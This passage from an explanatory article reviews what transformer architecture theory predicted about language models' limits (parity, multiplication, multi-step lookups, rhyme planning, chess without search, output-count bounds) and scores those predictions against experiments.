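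One of the failures is the language of strings in which the last symbol other than e is b. A hard-attention head with a mask can handle this easily, since it only has to read the most recent symbol that isn't e. Soft attention has to give that symbol more weight than all the earlier ones together, however many there are. Huang's networks did succeed on even-length strings of a's, although Bhattamishra's had scored 0% on the longer ones. The result probably changed because Huang's group started each training string at a random position, so that training used all the position vectors.

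All 17 languages lie in TC0, so the circuit bound does not distinguish between them. The same split appeared in later experiments at greater lengths. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 symbols for languages with a C-RASP program and got steadily worse on the others. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of.

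The theory still doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. According to the same paper, no general procedure can calculate this length from a C-RASP program, although researchers have found bounds for a version with limited precision. The original theorem covers only networks with learned position vectors, like GPT-2's, or with no position vectors. A failure to extend to longer inputs also matters less for a language model that was trained on inputs as long as those it will be given in use.

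### Long multiplication

Multiplication shows why these explanations should be kept separate. The product of two $N$-bit numbers is the sum of at most $N$ shifted copies of one of them, and majority gates can add $N$ numbers in constant depth. Multiplication is therefore in TC0, so the circuit bound gives no reason to expect a transformer to fail at it.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports that models as large as GPT-4 and Llama-3.2 90B still could not reliably multiply two four-digit numbers when they had to answer directly. Some researchers drew broad conclusions from failures like this. Dziri and colleagues suggested in 2023 that transformers solve problems by matching them to similar examples. Zhou and colleagues summarise this hypothesis as implying that transformers are fundamentally unable to learn systematic methods.

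Bai and colleagues studied the failure in a network small enough to analyze in detail, with two layers of four heads each. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, about a thousandth of the 81 million possible pairs. The network wrote only its answer, from right to left, one digit per pass. Fewer than 1% of its answers were completely correct, and a network with 12 layers did no better. The small network did just as badly on the products it had trained on, so the failure was not due to longer inputs or new examples.

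The usual method explains which digits are hard. Number the digits of the two factors $a$ and $b$ from the right, starting at 0. For each column $k$, add up the products that belong there and the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before:

$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor t_k / 10 \rfloor$$

The answer digit is $c_k$. For 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the calculation looks like this:

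| Column $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of digit products | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Their sum | 5 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 23 | 15 | 40 | 0 |
| Carry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Running total $t_k$ | 5 | 16 | 19 | 49 | 27 | 17 | 41 | 4 |
| Answer digit $c_k$ | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Did standard training learn it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

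The network quickly learned the product's two rightmost digits and its leftmost digit, which depends mostly on the leading digits of the two factors. It learned column 2 later but never learned columns 3 to 6, even with longer training. It still got about 81% of individual digits right, so a test that gave credit for each digit would have made it look fairly competent.

The same two-layer design can do the task. Bai and colleagues trained another network with this design on examples that included the intermediate steps, then removed eight tokens of those steps at each stage until only the question and answer were left. This network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any intermediate steps. Its first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer collects the products that each column needs.

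Bai and colleagues also found a simpler change that worked. During training, they required two heads in the second layer to predict the running total $t_k$ as well as the answer digit. Accuracy rose to 99% with the same layers, heads and products, so the failure came from the training signal. When the only feedback is whether the answer digit is right, partly calculating a middle column does little to reduce the training loss, and the network learns a solution that ignores some of the digits it needs.

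This comparison is the strongest way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. Two networks succeeded, so suitable weights exist at this size and input length, but standard training did not find them even with 12 layers. Bai and colleagues also mention a two-billion-parameter model from earlier work that reached 95% after training on multiplication, so the result of less than 1% does not apply to all transformers.

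*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that researchers should have asked what multiplication requires before asking what is wrong with the transformer. When numbers are written in a line, the digits that belong to one column are far apart. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The argument is convincing about the task, but the grid supplies much of the structure that standard training failed to discover. A language model receives the digits in a line and has to learn which ones belong together.

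## Testing predicted limits on trained language models

Bai and colleagues could trace the multiplication failure to training because their network was small enough to retrain in several ways. With a large commercial model, outsiders can usually do little more than give it problems and count the correct answers. The architecture is only one of many possible causes of a low score, so a fair test has to rule out as many of the others as it can.

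### Matching the test to the claim

A test of a claim about a single forward pass must stop the model from writing out its working. Many current models write a hidden chain of thought before they answer, so the tester has to switch this off and limit the answer's length. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, asked for direct answers and allowed 32 tokens for most questions. Generating 32 tokens takes 32 passes and could leave room for a short sum or two, so a stricter test would count only the first token. If the claim is about what language models can do in general, the test has to allow written reasoning and tools, because people use the models that way.

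A test should vary the number of steps a problem requires while keeping the rest of the problem the same. If a limit comes from depth, accuracy should fall as the number of steps increases, and the drop should come at a higher number of steps in a model with more layers. A single score on a hard benchmark can't show either pattern.

Researchers also have to check that the model did not memorise the answer. The simplest check is to change the names and numbers in a known problem. They can also generate random problems, or change the vectors inside the network and see whether the answer changes to match.

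One clear success by a trained model refutes the claim that no transformer of its size can do the task at that length. A failure is much weaker evidence for the claim, because it shows only that one set of weights failed with one kind of prompt. If models of every size fail, a limit becomes more plausible, but they may all have failed because they had the same kind of training.

### School arithmetic and competition problems

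Kurtulush applied this kind of test to GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that mostly take two to eight steps. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers, got 39.9% of 800 problems right when it answered directly and 93.8% when it could write out its working. The table groups the problems by the number of calculations in the reference solution.

| Calculations | Problems | Direct answer | With written working |
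|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2 to 3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row has few problems, and the model solved only one of them directly. Even so, direct answers get much worse after three calculations, while answers with working hardly change. Memorised answers explain little of the gap. On GSM-Symbolic, a version with new names and numbers, the same model scored 30.4% directly and 90.1% with working.

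These results are consistent with a limit on how much sequential work one pass can do, but they don't establish one. Seven or eight calculations are far fewer than 64 layers. When answering directly, Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) got 13.8% of the GSM8K problems right, while a smaller Qwen model (28 layers) got 23.1%, so the number of layers does not determine the score. Kurtulush took the idea from Chen and colleagues' theorem about composing functions, but acknowledges that the theorem does not apply at realistic prompt lengths.

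It is also hard to tell which theorem a real benchmark tests. Kurtulush classed ARC, a set of school science questions, as a form of PARITY that depends on only a few bits. When another language model sorted the questions one by one, it classified 1.5% of them that way. On ARC and on MMLU, a broad test mostly of factual knowledge, writing out their reasoning raised the three models' scores by at most 4.6 points.

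*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models on harder mathematics. It compared their accuracy after a full chain of thought with their accuracy when the chain was replaced with filler and they had to answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, kept the most accuracy, but it lost 82 points on the harder 2024 AIME contest. All four models had learned to answer after a chain, so a model trained to answer directly might do better. The 33% is therefore closer to the minimum that a model of this size can achieve in one pass than to the maximum.

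He and colleagues also put the chains' sentences in random order, which lowered scores by at most 4.5 points. Putting the tokens in random order lowered scores as much as deleting the chain. A sentence in the finished chain usually contains the answer, and the final pass only has to find that sentence.

### Two lookups

Two layers are enough to chain two lookups, so a model with dozens of layers should easily do so in a short text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last is a question about a birth year. Guessing among the three years is correct 33.3% of the time.

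No model in the study reliably did better than guessing, even with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Changing the wording or answer format made no difference. Linear models, which replace standard attention with a mechanism that needs less computation, also failed, so the problem is not specific to transformers.

Depth doesn't seem to be the problem either. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that large language models tend to guess when the prompt contains distracting statements. A three-layer transformer trained to answer similar questions also guessed for a long time during training, but then its accuracy suddenly jumped to 100%. Ordinary text probably gives a model too little practice at this kind of question.

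In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained networks similar to GPT-2 on questions that required two, three or four lookups. The networks learned to answer in one pass, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of lookups, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Training on easier questions first reduced the amount of data needed but did not eliminate this growth.

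Large models can already do two lookups in a row on familiar facts without writing down the intermediate result. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is, and found that its internal vectors represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had simply memorised "Austin" as the answer to this question, the replacement should not have produced "Sacramento".

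### Tracing a path without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a puzzle whose number of hidden steps is easy to control. Several paths of equal length lead from a central point. The prompt lists the links and names the end point of one path, and the model must give the first point on that path. All the paths look alike near the centre, so the model must follow the links to find the answer.

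An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to do this for paths of up to three steps. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B on the puzzle, and both reached five steps. GPT-5.4 reached seven with its hidden reasoning switched off and some solved examples in the prompt. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of paths.

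The other experiments point to training as the obstacle, although such a small gain from such a large increase in size looks like an architectural limit. If depth were the obstacle, adding layers to the small transformer should have helped, but it did not. The large models never learned six-step paths when trained only on those paths, yet models trained on five-step paths could solve some puzzles with up to eight steps. The small transformer learned to trace six steps in one pass, with only two paths to choose from, when the written steps were gradually removed during training, as Bai and colleagues had done for multiplication.

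Saparov and colleagues had already trained small transformers to search at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass by mixing easy and hard problems. Suitable weights therefore exist, but they are hard to find through training when the only feedback is whether the final answer is right. When the models could write out intermediate steps, they learned to trace 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

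A different design may also make the method easier to find. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) examines models that feed hidden vectors back into the network instead of writing tokens. It reports that one of these models learned a search procedure without training on any intermediate steps, and that its hidden vectors carried partial results from one round to the next.

### A task with a known ceiling

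He and colleagues also tested a task for which theory predicts the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on random inputs, which they call the task's ceiling. Their main task is to track an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations. This is the same as tracking five books when each move consists of an even number of swaps. For long lists the ceiling is one in 60, no better than guessing, assuming, as with the books, that TC0 and NC1 are different.

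Small transformers agreed well with the theory. During training, He and colleagues gave them the correct orientation after every rotation. Networks with two, four and eight layers could then track about 8, 30 and 110 rotations in one pass, so the limit rose with depth. Combining rotations in pairs at each layer would cover 4, 16 and 256. The two shallower networks tracked more than that, so they apparently combined more than two rotations at a time, and another method might do better still.

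He and colleagues then described the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, the models got at most 3% right at every length from 4 to 16 rotations. The theorem cannot explain this result, although He and colleagues present the two as agreeing. Its ceiling applies only to sufficiently long lists, and a four-layer network had tracked about 30 rotations. The Qwen models also did just as badly on two related tasks whose ceiling is 100%. They probably failed because they lacked training on such problems.

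### Planning a rhyme

Some people predicted that language models would lack certain abilities altogether. A common argument was that a model cannot plan ahead because it produces one token at a time. Researchers at Anthropic expected to confirm this when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They thought it would write most of the second line without much forethought and look for a rhyme at the end.

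Instead, the researchers found that after the first line of one couplet ended in "grab it", the model's vectors already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word before it began the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme.

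The argument fails because a transformer can compute more than the token it outputs. The vectors at the end of the first line can contain information about a word several positions later, and attention makes those vectors available while the model writes the words in between. *What's the plan?* reports similar behaviour in many models. Altering a model's internal vectors with the paper's simpler methods could change which rhyme the model produced or which answer it gave to a question.

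This planning covers only one line of verse, and Anthropic notes that its methods capture only a fraction of the model's computation. The experiment shows that a model can plan ahead even though it generates one token at a time, but it shows little about how far ahead a model can plan.

### Chess without search

People still made a similar argument about chess in 2023. Strong chess programs examine many possible continuations before each move. A language model does a fixed amount of computation per token and has no built-in search, so, the argument went, it should play badly.

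The first attempts came soon after GPT-2. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) describes how the version with 774 million parameters learned to generate plausible moves from written records of games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a much stronger test in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to estimate the chance of winning after a given move, using 15.3 billion estimates from Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does search.

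The table compares their networks with other programs. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above another should score about 91% in games between them.

| Player | Searches during play | Elo in the tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
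| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

On the chess website Lichess, the largest transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. Just 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorisation does not explain its success on them.

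The network does run more than once per turn, because it scores each legal move separately, and a typical position has about 30. But no pass can use the result of another, so this is not a search through continuations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies another transformer, the 15-layer BT4, which chooses a move in a single pass. Playing this way, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

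The prediction did not account for the possibility that a network can learn to approximate the results of a search without carrying one out. Much of the computation happens before the game, since producing Stockfish's estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. Search during play still adds 440 rating points to Leela's value network, enough to score about 93% against the version without search.

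### Mathematics

The broadest claim was that transformers cannot reason at all. It is a stronger version of Dziri and colleagues' matching hypothesis, and the mathematical results of 2026 refute it for models that can write and use tools.

On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, produced with Claude, of the full hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, AI had by then helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September. The models could not have memorised solutions to these problems, because none existed. The mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, but nobody had combined them before.

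These results are not evidence about what a model can do in one pass. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At ten tokens per line and one pass per token, writing that much text takes 170 million passes.

The length also makes the proof a good test of LeCun's argument about compounding errors. If mistakes could not be corrected, the error rate per line would have to be below about four in 100 million for an even chance of getting all 17 million lines right. A proof checker makes such accuracy unnecessary, but many other tasks have no such checker. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models that are very good at mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding.

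### Depth, width and the number of outputs

Some predictions from the architecture have held up in experiments. Levine and colleagues (2020) asked how a designer should divide a fixed number of parameters between depth and width. For a simplified transformer, they proved that extra layers add much more expressivity than extra width, but only up to a depth that grows with the logarithm of the width. A small model can therefore be too deep, and the best depth should rise slowly as models get wider. The team trained networks of 6 to 48 layers and found this pattern. The theory gave only the form of the relationship, so they used the experiments to estimate the constants a designer would need.

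Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derived a limit with explicit numbers. Suppose a prompt consists of $m$ vectors with $d$ numbers each. If every number lies between $-r$ and $r$, and the network cannot distinguish values closer together than $\varepsilon$, it can distinguish at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

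prompts. If the surrounding program always picks the top-scoring token, each prompt leads to one text. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, there are $|V|^n$ texts of length $n$. Some of them must therefore be out of reach when

$$n > m \cdot \frac{d \, \ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}$$

Beyond this length, the share of texts that the model can produce shrinks by a factor of $|V|$ with each extra token. As a rough estimate, one prompt vector in GPT-2 with 16 bits per number holds 25,600 bits and one output token takes 15.6 bits, so each vector can select a text of at most about 1,640 tokens.

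To test the prediction, Meyer and colleagues froze several models and adjusted only the prompt vectors, trying to make each model reproduce a given text exactly. They used book passages and random strings, with one to five prompt vectors. The search nearly always succeeded for texts up to a certain length, but quickly began to fail for longer ones. This length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of prompt vectors, as the formula predicts.

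For book passages, the simple formula predicted limits 7.8 to 20.4 times higher than the measured ones in seven models. A refined version accounts for the vectors occupying only part of the available space and for some tokens being easier to produce than others. Its limits were 4.6 to 10.8 times higher than the measured ones. The true gap may be smaller, because the search may have missed suitable prompts.

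Ordinary prompts are much more restricted than freely chosen vectors. There are only $|V|^m$ prompts of $m$ tokens, so they can produce at most $|V|^m$ different texts, which excludes nearly all texts longer than $m$ tokens. This limit matters little in practice because people rarely need an arbitrary string of tokens.

Meyer and colleagues also apply their theory to copying, less convincingly. They trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy collapsed on longer ones. But in this task the prompt contains the string, so the number of possible prompts grows with the number of possible outputs. Their separate bound for prompts of any length doesn't explain the collapse either, because at GPT-2's width it excludes nothing shorter than $10^{1{,}100}$ tokens, even with extremely coarse precision. The collapse looks more like the usual difficulty with inputs longer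 than those in training.

### Scoring the predictions

The table gives the date of each claim, or of a well-known version of it.

| Date | Design feature | Claimed consequence | Did a theorem support it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Output layer narrower than the vocabulary | Wrong probabilities for natural language | Yes, if language has high rank, which is unproved | Little effect on the likeliest tokens, probably more on training |
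| 2018 | Fixed number of layers | Failure on inputs with more elements than layers | Only for tasks that need one step per element | Wrong for parity and similar tasks |
| 2019 | Window of 1,024 tokens | No use of earlier text | Yes | Right for GPT-2; later models have longer windows |
| 2019 | Attention | No PARITY on long strings | Only for hard attention | Wrong for soft attention, though training rarely finds a general solution |
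| 2020 | Tokens hide their letters | Poor spelling | No | Right for smaller models, wrong for larger ones |
| 2020 | Fixed number of layers | Too little deliberation for general intelligence | No | Does not cover models that reason in writing |
| 2020 | Division between depth and width | Best depth rises slowly with width | Yes, for a simplified network | Right in form, with constants from experiments |
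| 2023 | Fixed computation per token, no search | No strong chess | No | Wrong |
| 2023 | One token after another | Errors make long outputs fail | Only if errors are independent and final | Wrong where something catches the errors |
| 2023 | None in particular | No real reasoning | No | Wrong for models that write and use tools |
| 2024 | Heads carry a limited number of bits | One layer cannot chain two lookups in large tables | Yes | No test at the required size; two layers avoid the limit |
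| Until 2025 | One token at a time | No planning | No | Wrong for rhymes |
| 2026 | Fixed number of layers | Chance accuracy on long lists of rotations in one pass | Yes, if TC0 and NC1 differ | Small networks fit; large models fail much earlier than the theorem requires |
| 2026 | Limited precision | Reachable text length grows at most in proportion to the prompt | Yes | Right; the refined bound is 5 to 11 times too high |

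A theorem did not guarantee a useful prediction, since several of the theorems in the table concern a simplified network or extremely long inputs. Most of the predictions that failed outright assumed there was only one way to do the task. People who expected models to play chess badly assumed that a strong player must search during the game, and people who expected models not to plan assumed that a model must write down a plan to have one.

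A network cannot produce more texts than there are prompts it can distinguish, however it works internally. This bound on outputs gives a number for a particular model, and Meyer and colleagues could measure the same quantity under nearly the same conditions.

Meyer and colleagues, like Levine and colleagues, predicted how one quantity changes with another, so both groups could compare their theories with many measurements. When the predictions from Meyer and colleagues' simple formula turned out to be up to 20 times too high, they could look for the cause and improve the formula. The chess argument did not specify how strong a player without search could become, so its supporters had no similar way to find out it was wrong until a transformer played well.
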